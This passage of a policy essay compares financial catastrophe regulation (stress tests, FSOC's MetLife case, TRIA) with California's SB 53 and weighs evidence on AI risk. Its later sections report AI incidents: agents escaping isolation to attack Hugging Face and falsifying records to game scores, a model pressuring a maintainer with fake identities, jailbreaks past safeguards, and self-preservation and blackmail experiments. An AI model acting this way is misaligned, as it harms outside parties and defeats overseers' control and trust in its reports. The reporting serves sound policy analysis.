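Dodd-Frank selects banks for stricter standards by size, much as the AI bills select developers by computing power and revenue. The threshold was originally $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply the standards to banks with as little as $100 billion. Supporters of the increase thought regional banks were too small to endanger the whole financial system.

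In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. The bank had about $209 billion in assets, less than the new threshold. Regulators closed it and, fearing runs on other banks, guaranteed even the deposits above the normal insurance limit. A firm below a size threshold, or one that regulators treat lightly because of its size, can still endanger the wider system. The AI bills could likewise miss a small developer that poses serious risks, as California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53.

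Dodd-Frank has no such threshold for companies that aren't banks. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of regulators led by the Treasury Secretary, can designate individual companies whose "material financial distress" or ordinary activities could threaten U.S. financial stability. Congress didn't say how many dollars of damage would amount to such a threat. Once the FSOC designates a company, the Fed supervises it and sets standards for it.

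### Living wills and imaginary recessions

The largest banks must write resolution plans, or living wills, explaining how they could fail without a taxpayer rescue. The plan must assume the bank has failed, so a bank can't just say that it is sound. In April 2016 the Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) rejected plans from five of the eight biggest banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. If a bank doesn't fix a rejected plan, regulators can make it hold more capital and eventually sell parts of its business. By contrast, California has no power to reject an AI developer's plan for being unconvincing.

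In the annual stress test, the Fed estimates what would happen to large banks in a severe recession. The Federal Reserve (2026) tested 32 banks this year. Its "severely adverse" scenario, with some of the figures from FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, looks like this:

- unemployment rises by about 5.5 percentage points, to 10 percent;
- economic output falls 4.6 percent from its peak;
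- share prices fall 58 percent;
- commercial property loses 39 percent of its value, and houses lose 30 percent;
- the extra interest that companies pay to borrow, compared with the government, widens to 5.7 percentage points.

The Fed warned that its stress test scenarios "are not forecasts and should not be interpreted as predictions". Regulators also publish a baseline scenario, which does resemble a forecast. According to RegReport's *Agencies release stress test scenarios with 28 variables for '26* (2026), the baseline is in line with a survey of private forecasters, while the FDIC describes the severe scenario as "hypothetical". The severe scenario has included a deep recession every year for more than a decade, but the Fed was not predicting one each year.

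The imaginary recession costs banks real money. In the June results, the 32 banks lost $708 billion, of which $625 billion came from bad loans, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress"*. Their combined capital ratio, roughly shareholders' money as a share of assets weighted by risk, fell from 12.8 percent to 11.2 percent. The Fed uses each bank's own fall to set a "stress capital buffer", for which the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the formula:

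buffer = the larger of (projected fall in the capital ratio + four quarters of dividends) and 2.5 percent

Suppose a bank has $400 billion of risk-weighted assets. Its capital ratio falls by 2.4 percentage points in the stress test, and its dividends add another 0.6, so its buffer is 3 percent, or $12 billion. If a milder recession lowered the ratio by 1.4 points, the total would be 2 percent, so the 2.5 percent minimum would apply and the buffer would be $10 billion. The calculation doesn't include the probability of the recession.

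Banks complain about the Fed's stress tests much as AI companies complain about catastrophe bills. Six trade associations told the Fed that its 2026 scenario was too severe, according to FindKnowDo's *Associations Ask Fed to Recalibrate "Overly Severe" 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*. They argued that because the scenario directly affects capital requirements, it should consider risks that banks "may plausibly face". Bank groups had also sued the Fed in December 2024, mainly over its secrecy about its stress-test models. On September 30, 2026, the Fed voted 6-1 to seek public comment on its models and scenarios every year and to average results over two years, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*.

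The Fed can at least point to a precedent for its scenario. In the crisis of 2007 to 2009, US unemployment also peaked at 10 percent and share prices fell by 57 percent. But relying on experience can mislead the Fed. The Levy Economics Institute points out that the Fed's scenarios assume interest rates fall in a recession, so they omit the case where rates stay high and banks' bonds lose value. Silicon Valley Bank failed after rising rates had cut the value of its bonds. The AI bills could likewise list severe routes to catastrophe and still omit the one that occurs.

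### MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council

FSOC designated MetLife in December 2014. It feared that MetLife's failure would hurt the firms that had lent to it or done business with it, and that MetLife might have to sell assets so fast that markets fell. It also thought that MetLife's complexity would make it hard to wind down, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Risk Is in the Eye of the Beholder*. The only other companies FSOC had designated were the insurers AIG and Prudential and the finance arm of General Electric.

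MetLife sued in January 2015. A court could overturn the designation only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", the usual legal test for a poorly reasoned agency decision. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, decided on March 30, 2016, Judge Rosemary Collyer found that it was. She accepted that MetLife was a financial company FSOC could designate, but faulted how FSOC had reached its decision.

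Collyer's objection about likelihood came from FSOC's own 2012 guidance. FSOC had said it would judge how much harm a company's failure could do by its size, its links to other firms and the difficulty of replacing its services. It would judge how vulnerable the company was to failing by its borrowing, access to cash and existing supervision. In MetLife's case, FSOC used all six factors to judge the harm. As the law firm Simpson Thacher (2016) summarized the ruling, FSOC didn't assess how likely MetLife was to fail but "simply assumed that a failure would occur". Collyer held that FSOC couldn't abandon its published method without admitting the change and explaining it.

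She also found that FSOC had not properly estimated the damage. Its guidance defined a threat to financial stability as one severe enough to do significant harm to the broader economy. FSOC had added up how much other firms had at stake in MetLife, but hadn't worked out how much they would lose or whether those losses would hurt the economy. A bank that lent an insurer $2 billion and recovered $1.8 billion in the insurer's bankruptcy would lose $200 million, which a large bank could easily absorb.

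The remaining problem was cost. MetLife had argued that designation would be expensive and might even weaken the company. FSOC replied that the cost to MetLife was irrelevant to whether its distress could threaten financial stability. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court rejected a power-plant rule because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had refused to consider cost when deciding whether to regulate the plants. Dechert's *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC* explains her reasoning that FSOC couldn't know whether designation did "significantly more harm than good" without considering cost.

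The government appealed. In FSOC's *Brief for Appellant* (2016), it argued that Dodd-Frank allows for the uncertainty of financial crises, and that FSOC had never committed to estimating the likelihood of distress or the specific losses to other firms. The Constitutional Accountability Center (2017) supported the government, arguing that the proper question was what MetLife's distress would do to the country. The Trump administration dropped the appeal in January 2018, so no higher court ruled on the argument.

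### What the ruling requires of an AI regulator

Collyer held FSOC to a test it had set for itself, without deciding that every catastrophe rule must contain a probability. If FSOC had written in 2012 that it would assume a company's failure and study only the consequences, MetLife would have needed a different argument about likelihood. The ruling on cost goes further, because it concerns what Congress wanted FSOC to consider. But it is one trial judge's opinion, and other judges don't have to follow it.

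The MetLife case also concerns agencies. A legislature doesn't have to give the kind of reasoned explanation that FSOC owed MetLife, so a developer couldn't use the case to overturn SB 53 on the ground that California never estimated the chance of a disaster.

The FRONTIER Act is more exposed, because the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify suspending a particular model. Under the bill, a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material", which arguably requires more attention to likelihood than Dodd-Frank's "could". If the Secretary found that a stolen model could help someone kill 10,000 people, but never considered whether anyone was likely to steal it, the developer could argue that the Secretary had established only the size of the harm. The developer wouldn't need to cite guidance, since the requirement is in the bill. It could also cite Collyer on cost and argue that the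 Secretary had ignored the suspension's effect on users.

The developer wouldn't necessarily win. "Material" doesn't mean "more likely than not", and a judge might accept evidence of weak security and interested thieves without a numerical probability. The MetLife ruling is best read as a warning to regulators to reason about likelihood, even if they can't quantify it.

### FSOC changes its mind

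In its 2019 guidance, FSOC promised to weigh costs against benefits before designating a company, and to assess how likely the company was to get into distress. FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) dropped both commitments. In March 2026, FSOC (2026) proposed to restore them. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) adds that FSOC would prefer to regulate risky activities across the industry, and would designate individual companies only if that didn't work.

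According to the U.S. Treasury, FSOC would designate a company under the proposal only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs. A company would also get a chance to fix a problem before being designated. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) connects the cost-benefit test to the MetLife ruling. In July, FSOC was still working toward a final version, and *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), an account of its September 29 meeting, mentions no vote on it.

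The argument for considering likelihood uses the same break-even calculation that applies to the AI thresholds. If an insurer's failure would do $200 billion of damage, and designation would halve the yearly chance of failure at a cost of $500 million a year, designation is worthwhile only if the yearly chance without designation is above 1 in 200.

But estimates are least reliable for the companies that matter most. In 2006, AIG had a very high credit rating, and historically about one in 5,000 companies with that rating had defaulted within a year. Two years later the government had to rescue it, eventually committing about $182 billion. A regulator using the historical figure in 2006 would probably have left AIG alone. Even an accurate estimate could do harm, because officially announcing that an insurer was likely to fail might start a run that made it fail.

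Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, written with two other groups, warns that the proposal will make it harder to designate dangerous firms. That is probably right, but FSOC's record suggests that the likelihood test isn't the main obstacle. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that FSOC hasn't designated a firm in more than a decade. By the end of 2018, FSOC had released every firm it had previously designated. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by the federal financial regulators' inspectors general, found that the committee responsible for designations hadn't met in five years because nobody had selected a company for it to consider. FSOC designated no firms under either the 2019 guidance, which required an estimate of likelihood, or the 2023 guidance, which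 didn't. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act's suspension power might worry less about the definition of catastrophic risk than about whether any Secretary will want to use the power.

### Dollar thresholds for terrorism

The attacks of September 11, 2001, cost insurers more than $30 billion. Many then stopped covering terrorism, and developers struggled to finance large buildings without the cover. In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses and promises them federal help with very large losses. Several dollar thresholds determine who pays:

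1. The Treasury Secretary must certify that an attack was an act of terrorism, which requires more than $5 million in insured losses.
2. Losses from certified attacks must exceed $200 million across the industry in a year. This is the program's "trigger".
3. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of the premiums it earned the year before on the types of insurance the act covers.
4. Above the deductible, the government pays 80 percent and the insurer 20 percent.
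5. The help stops when total losses reach $100 billion in a year. Beyond that, neither the government nor an insurer that has paid its deductible owes more, much as nuclear operators' liability ends at a cap.

After smaller disasters, Treasury must recover its money through a surcharge on business insurance policies.

The trigger can make a large difference to a small insurer, which may pay less if its competitors lose more. Suppose a company earned $50 million in relevant premiums last year, so its deductible is $10 million, and an attack leaves it with $60 million in claims. If industry-wide losses are $190 million, it pays the whole $60 million. If they are $210 million, it pays $20 million (its deductible plus a fifth of the remaining $50 million) and the government pays $40 million.

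The Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* reports that Treasury has never certified an attack, so the program has never paid a claim. Treasury did not certify the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which killed three people and injured more than 260. If at least 48 of those injuries were serious, the bombing would have exceeded SB 53's casualty threshold, but TRIA counts casualties only through the resulting insurance claims.

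Congress has changed the figures in the terrorism-insurance program several times to move costs between taxpayers and insurers. In January 2015, after letting the program lapse for 12 days, it decided to raise the trigger gradually from $100 million to $200 million and cut the government's share from 85 to 80 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A change in a catastrophe threshold can reflect a bargain over who should pay rather than a new estimate of how much damage attacks will cause.

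The program will expire at the end of 2027 unless Congress extends it. In June 2026 the House voted 373-15 to extend it through 2034, according to Roundtable Weekly's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026). The House bill would also raise the certification floor to $10 million starting in 2029. A proposed committee amendment, described in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, would have raised the trigger to $250 million and shortened the extension to five years.

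The Senate passed its own bill by unanimous consent on September 28, according to *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026). Both chambers want to extend the program by seven years but disagree about thresholds, and they had not resolved the difference by the end of September, according to *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026).

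### Financial and AI rules side by side

| Rule | Size of harm | Cause | Likelihood | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank stress test | Losses in a prescribed recession | Economic shocks the Fed chooses | Not considered | Bank may need more capital |
| Resolution plan | Failure of the bank | Any | Failure assumed | Regulators can reject the plan |
| FSOC designation | Threat to US financial stability, no number | A company's distress or activities | "Could"; guidance has varied | Fed supervises the company |
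| TRIA | More than $5 million per attack and $200 million a year | Certified terrorism | Losses have already happened | Government shares insured losses |
| SB 53 | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion | Listed routes | "Foreseeable and material" | Large developer must assess and plan |

TRIA is the closest match to SB 53 in its use of dollar figures, but it adds together losses from separate attacks in the same year. Three certified attacks in one year, each costing insurers $80 million, would together pass the $200 million trigger. Under SB 53, three cyberattacks that each did $400 million of property damage would pass the $1 billion threshold only if a court treated them as a single incident. Exact dollar figures are also easier to apply under TRIA, because insurers apply them to claims after an attack, while a developer has to compare SB 53's figures with a disaster that hasn't happened.

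Stress tests and living wills partly support the defenders of the AI bills, because American law has for years made banks prepare for hypothetical disasters with no stated probability, and has attached heavier consequences than anything in SB 53. Critics can reply that regulators know how banks fail and that the recession in the Fed's stress tests resembles one people remember, whereas regulators have neither that knowledge nor a remembered example for a model that escapes control.

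Finance law also covers falls in share prices, which the AI bills leave out. On May 6, 2010, automated trading contributed to a "flash crash" in which American shares briefly lost nearly $1 trillion. If a frontier model trading without supervision caused a similar crash, and prices didn't recover, SB 53's equity exclusion would exclude the whole fall in share prices, and the crash might not fit any of the routes to harm that the bill lists either. FSOC would have good reason to care about such a crash, and at its July 2026 meeting it discussed what AI might do to capital markets.

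## Whether the listed harms are foreseeable

Critics and defenders of the AI bills disagree most about whether harms as large as those in the statutes are likely enough to justify legislation. By December 2026 there was strong evidence that frontier models could do some of the things the statutes list, especially break into computers. But no publicly known incident had caused, or come close to causing, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage in any of the ways listed.

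### What "foreseeable and material" demands

A judge interpreting SB 53 would probably start with negligence law. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a car hit a roadside phone booth and injured the man inside, who couldn't get the door open. Another car had hit a booth at the same spot about 20 months earlier. The California Supreme Court let the case go to a jury, saying that a foreseeable harm need not be "more probable than not", as long as a reasonably thoughtful person would take account of it.

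Courts are more reluctant to find a harm foreseeable when it depends on someone else's crime. In *Wiener v. Southcoast Childcare Centers* (2004), a man deliberately drove through a day-care center's fence and killed two children. The California Supreme Court held that the defendants couldn't have foreseen this, although a vehicle had once broken through the fence by accident. Under that reasoning, an accident caused by a model would be weak evidence that its developer could have foreseen a terrorist using it.

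SB 53 requires the size of the harm to be foreseeable, whereas ordinary negligence law requires this only of the kind of harm. Someone who carelessly starts a small fire usually has to pay even if it burns down far more than anyone expected. To meet SB 53's definition, the developer must be able to foresee a disaster with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. A $50,000 cyberattack by an unsupervised model makes further attacks foreseeable, but not necessarily one that does 20,000 times as much damage.

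A court might borrow the meaning of "material" from securities law. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court said that whether uncertain merger talks are material to investors depends on both the probability and the magnitude of the event. On that test, a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 casualties would count for as much as a 1 in 5 chance of 50, since the expected number of casualties is 10 in both cases. But SB 53 doesn't adopt this test, and a court might prefer a fixed minimum probability.

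### Weapons

Chemical weapons have already caused harm on this scale without AI. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and severely injuring about 50 others. The cult had trained chemists and a lot of money, and its attempts at biological weapons failed. For SB 53, the relevant evidence is about whether a model would let less skilled people succeed.

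California's legislators had little evidence in 2025 that the listed harms were foreseeable. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students got past chatbots' safeguards and identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it couldn't measure how much the chatbots added. The committee also cited a 2022 experiment in which an AI system proposed 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents in six hours. That system was a specialized tool for designing drugs, and SB 53 wouldn't have covered it.

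Controlled trials are better evidence because they compare people who have a model with similar people who have only the internet. RAND, a research institute, and OpenAI each published one in 2024. Anthropic published one in 2025, and the research group Active Site published one in 2026 that it had run in a real laboratory.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Small teams, over up to seven weeks | Plan a biological attack | No significant difference in how workable judges found the plans |
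| OpenAI | 50 biology PhDs and 50 students | Answer questions about creating a biological threat | Accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for the PhDs and 0.25 for the students, neither significant |
| Anthropic | Small groups, over up to two days | Write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon | Average score of 63 percent with Claude Opus 4, 25 percent without a model |
| Active Site | 153 novices, over eight weeks | Do laboratory tasks similar to those involved in making a virus | 5.2 percent finished the core tasks with a model, 6.6 percent without |

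The last two results can both be true because they measure different things. A model can greatly improve a written plan without helping much with practical laboratory skills. Still, Active Site's participants did somewhat better with a model on four of the five separate tasks. Its researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (success becomes less likely) to 2.62.

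That range is wide because very few people in either group finished. If 6.6 percent of people succeed without help, a trial would need more than 600 participants to have a good chance of detecting that a model doubled the rate. Active Site's result is therefore good evidence against the claim that a mid-2025 chatbot could give novices a virologist's skills, but only weak evidence against a smaller effect. It also doesn't show what the much stronger models of late 2026 can do.

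In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and with tighter security for its weights, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed these protections. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT Agent that July, though it said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies evidently thought the risk worth spending money on before SB 53 became law, which makes it harder for a developer to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

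The filters lower the risk but don't remove it. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described an automated technique for producing "universal jailbreaks", inputs that reliably get past a model's safeguards. The technique worked against the best-defended systems. A separate AISI study tested removing dangerous material from the training data of openly released protein models. The removal was effective, but its effect didn't necessarily last if someone trained the model further.

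Even a reliable measurement of how much a model helps attackers isn't enough to estimate the probability of a successful attack, which also depends on how many groups try. Suppose 20 groups attempt a biological attack over the next decade, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without AI. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.02. If a model makes each group 2.5 times as likely to succeed, the expected number rises to 0.05, or one attack every 200 years. With 2,000 such groups, the expected number rises from two attacks a decade to five. The trials can measure the increase in each group's chance of success, but the number of groups has to come from intelligence agencies and guesswork.

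### Cyberattacks

There is much more evidence for cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability, and instead gave it to selected organizations to find and fix flaws in their own software. A company has a commercial reason to describe its product as dangerously powerful, so outside tests matter. AISI tested the model and found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulations.

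The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. It found a jump in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but was unsure how much the model had improved at finding them. The review supports Anthropic's decision but suggests a smaller leap than some of the coverage did.

Keeping a model private probably delays the spread of its capabilities by only months. AISI found that the best open models, which anyone can download, performed about as well at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap is the same for Mythos Preview, an open model would match it by about the end of 2026.

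By then criminals were using AI agents widely. On November 24 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

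These warnings are the best evidence so far that AI is making attacks more common outside the laboratory. But neither agency reported a loss of $1 billion from a single incident. Most of the attackers also seem to be people using AI as a tool, so much of what the FBI warns about may fall outside SB 53's clause on unsupervised conduct.

An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows how fine the line between an attack with meaningful human oversight and one without it can be. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organizations and got into a few of them. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. If those decisions included choosing the targets and approving the theft of data, a court would probably call that meaningful oversight.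 If a group automated those decisions too, its attack would meet the definition, even if the victims noticed no difference.

Ordinary malware has already done damage above the threshold, as NotPetya probably did in 2017, so a model would not need superhuman ability to do the same. Defenders can use the same models to repair software before anyone attacks it, and nobody yet knows whether they or the attackers will gain more.

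### Loss of control

When California legislators discussed loss of control in 2025, nearly all their examples came from experiments. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, one model had tried to preserve itself by copying its code over its replacement, and another had threatened to blackmail an engineer, but researchers had set up both situations. The committee noted that experts disagreed considerably about the danger, partly because there was little evidence.

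The evidence grew considerably in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and were looking for another way to get a passing score.

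METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents recognized that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. About 7 percent of the records METR examined contained falsified entries, all of them small. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

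METR concentrated on one week, read most of the records with AI tools that it calls often unreliable, and let OpenAI remove confidential details from its account. It accepted free use of OpenAI's models but no payment. Its main findings are about what the agents did, which the records show fairly directly, while its findings about why they did it depend more on interpretation.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents during the hacking test, but they got around this and attacked an outside company. A skeptic can rightly say that agents hacking in a hacking test is not a machine uprising, but SB 53's clause on evading control doesn't require one. Mark Lemley's doubts about rogue AI are still reasonable if "rogue" means a machine with ambitions of its own, though they are much less convincing as an argument that models won't act outside their developers' control.

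AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a British test from the same month, with 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge across seven models. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and some safety filters off. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

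AISI found no resulting real-world harm and stressed that no model had broken out of its test environment. The case may therefore fit SB 53's clause on unsupervised cyberattacks better than the one on evading control. But AISI wrote that in several instances the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

A mistaken belief that it was in a test doesn't fully explain why Mythos 5 attacked its targets. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation to find out whether the model thought the people it dealt with were simulated. Mythos 5 often reasoned that they were, but gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos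 5's were the most pronounced.

Other cases came to light over the summer. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four in which Claude models got into outside companies' systems during tests. The models had been told there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. Mission Local reports similar intrusions by Meta's systems, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions dozens of lesser incidents that METR documented across the major companies.

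Any rate calculated from these cases depends heavily on which runs one counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five. Anthropic's first search of its own records found three incidents in roughly 141,000 test transcripts, or one in 47,000. The UK AISI rate is almost 10,000 times as high, but the models, the tests and the definition of an incident all differed. Neither figure describes ordinary use by the public, where the filters are on.

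Estimating the chance of a large incident from the number of small ones requires an assumption about how much rarer incidents become as damage grows. Suppose models cause 10 incidents a year with at least $1 million of damage. If incidents ten times as costly are 12.6 times as rare, one of at least $1 billion should happen about once in 200 years. If they are 32 times as rare, it should happen about once in 3,300 years. The figure of 10 is invented, and the number of incidents could rise quickly as companies run more agents. But the example shows why the events of 2026 make loss of control clearly foreseeable without making a catastrophe from it likely.

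### What California has learned under SB 53

SB 53's reporting system has not yet produced any public figures. According to AGORA's copy of the act, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized incident summaries starting January 1, 2027, and the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

The summary may not include the most prominent case, the Hugging Face break-in. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state's position was that the break-in did not meet the act's reporting threshold. This is presumably because nobody was hurt, since loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

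The act's separate rule about models that deceive their developers supports an argument the other way. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their records while OpenAI was testing whether they could hack, not whether they would falsify records. It is debatable whether the falsification materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, as the rule requires, but the state could at least have asked OpenAI to explain why it didn't.

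*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the same break-in was reportable in Europe, though future incidents may not be. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the request in August, after opposing the law the year before. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but SB 53's yearly review doesn't cover the definition of an incident.

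Newsom has since sought changes. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes an executive order of September 18 in which he asked state agencies for recommendations on wider incident reporting, mandatory independent checks and kill switches. In November his office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

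On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Bonta alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reports. If the court agrees, its ruling would help define what an AI developer should foresee. But the ruling would be about a break-in at one company, and it wouldn't establish that OpenAI should have foreseen a $1 billion disaster.

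### The California working group

The fullest official discussion of foreseeability came from the expert group whose advice SB 53 followed. Fei-Fei Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. In its June 2025 report, the group took no position on particular bills. It found that AI could bring large benefits, but without proper safeguards, powerful models could cause severe and perhaps irreversible harm. It also noted that evidence of models' potential to help with chemical and biological weapons had grown since Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

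The group didn't think legislators had to wait for a disaster. It argued that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would do great damage. The comparison is slightly flawed, because physicists understand a bomb far better than anyone understands a frontier model. But it is still a reasonable answer to the demand for a record of casualties, since good evidence about how something works can be enough to foresee harm from it.

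Much of the report is about who has that evidence. Tobacco companies knew more about smoking than the public did, and oil companies had accurate internal forecasts of climate change. The group thought AI companies might be in a similar position, and it recommended publishing safety practices, protecting whistleblowers, independent evaluation and incident reporting. Senator Scott Wiener's press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* applied the report's phrase "trust, but verify" to SB 53. The final act provides for less verification than the bill did, because the legislature removed the requirement for independent audits.

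The Assembly committee described the legislature's problem as an "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report, a review by nearly 100 experts. Legislators who act on limited evidence may pass measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in models' abilities may leave no time to prepare. In the summer of 2025, people could reasonably worry more about acting too soon. The incidents of 2026 strengthen the case for worrying about waiting too long, at least for cyberattacks and loss of control.

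### Estimates of probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways to arrive at a probability:

- From past cases, as a car insurer does. There is no past case of AI causing extinction, and no agreement on what would be similar enough to count.
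- From a theory of how the event comes about, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI.
- From the judgment of forecasters. This can work for elections and wars, where forecasters learn from many results, but not for an event that has never happened.

Forecasters disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at about 0.4 percent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

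Such disagreements take a long time to settle through experience. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 100 each year and another at 1 in 10,000, and an observer thinks each equally likely to be right. After 10 years without a disaster, the observer should still give the more worried forecaster a 47.5 percent chance of being right. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is convincing for forecasts of extinction, and it applies to anyone who quotes a p(doom) of 10 percent as though it were a measurement.

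The argument that the listed harms are unforeseeable applies less well to harms near the statutory thresholds. Insurers have records of cyberattacks costing more than $1 billion, historians have records of chemical attacks, and researchers have a growing list of incidents involving models. A forecaster would still have to guess how much frontier models change the risk, but could start from these records.

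Defenders of estimates also point out that a legislature can't avoid judging the risk by declining to name a number. If it passes no law, it is acting as though the risk were too small to justify one. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would be useful even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which do more good than harm only if the risk is high.

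### Which duties need an estimate

By that standard, a disclosure law is easier to defend than a ban. Reporting an incident requires no forecast, because the incident has already happened, and publishing a plan requires a rough judgment about which risks are worth planning for. Probability still matters, because the law has to be worth its cost, but paperwork costs little enough that people with quite different estimates of the risk can agree to it.

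Uncertainty can even be a reason for requiring tests and disclosure. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion, and suspending a model would cost $7 billion and prevent it. Officials think the chance of disaster is either 1 percent or 20 percent, and they don't know which, so they treat the two as equally likely. They should suspend the model, because the average chance of 10.5 percent means an expected loss of $10.5 billion. If a test could show which figure was right, they would suspend the model only in the 20 percent case. Their expected cost would fall from $7 billion to $4 billion, so the test would be worth up to $3 billion. Real tests are much less conclusive, but they cost far less than $3 billion.

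An emergency suspension needs better evidence than an insurance scheme does. Congress capped the liability of nuclear operators in 1957 as part of such a scheme, even though experts' estimates of the likelihood of a major accident differed by a factor of 10,000. The MetLife ruling suggests that a Secretary of Commerce who suspended a model under the FRONTIER Act might need to do more than assume the worst. If a test showed that a model could write destructive malware, the Secretary would also want to know how good its safeguards are, who has access to it and whether it has already acted outside its instructions.

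In the Hugging Face case, much of this evidence was in OpenAI's own records by July 11, when hundreds of agents were taking part in the attack, but OpenAI hadn't noticed it. The FRONTIER Act's reporting period would probably not have started until OpenAI noticed, so the Secretary could still have learned of the attack only after it was over.
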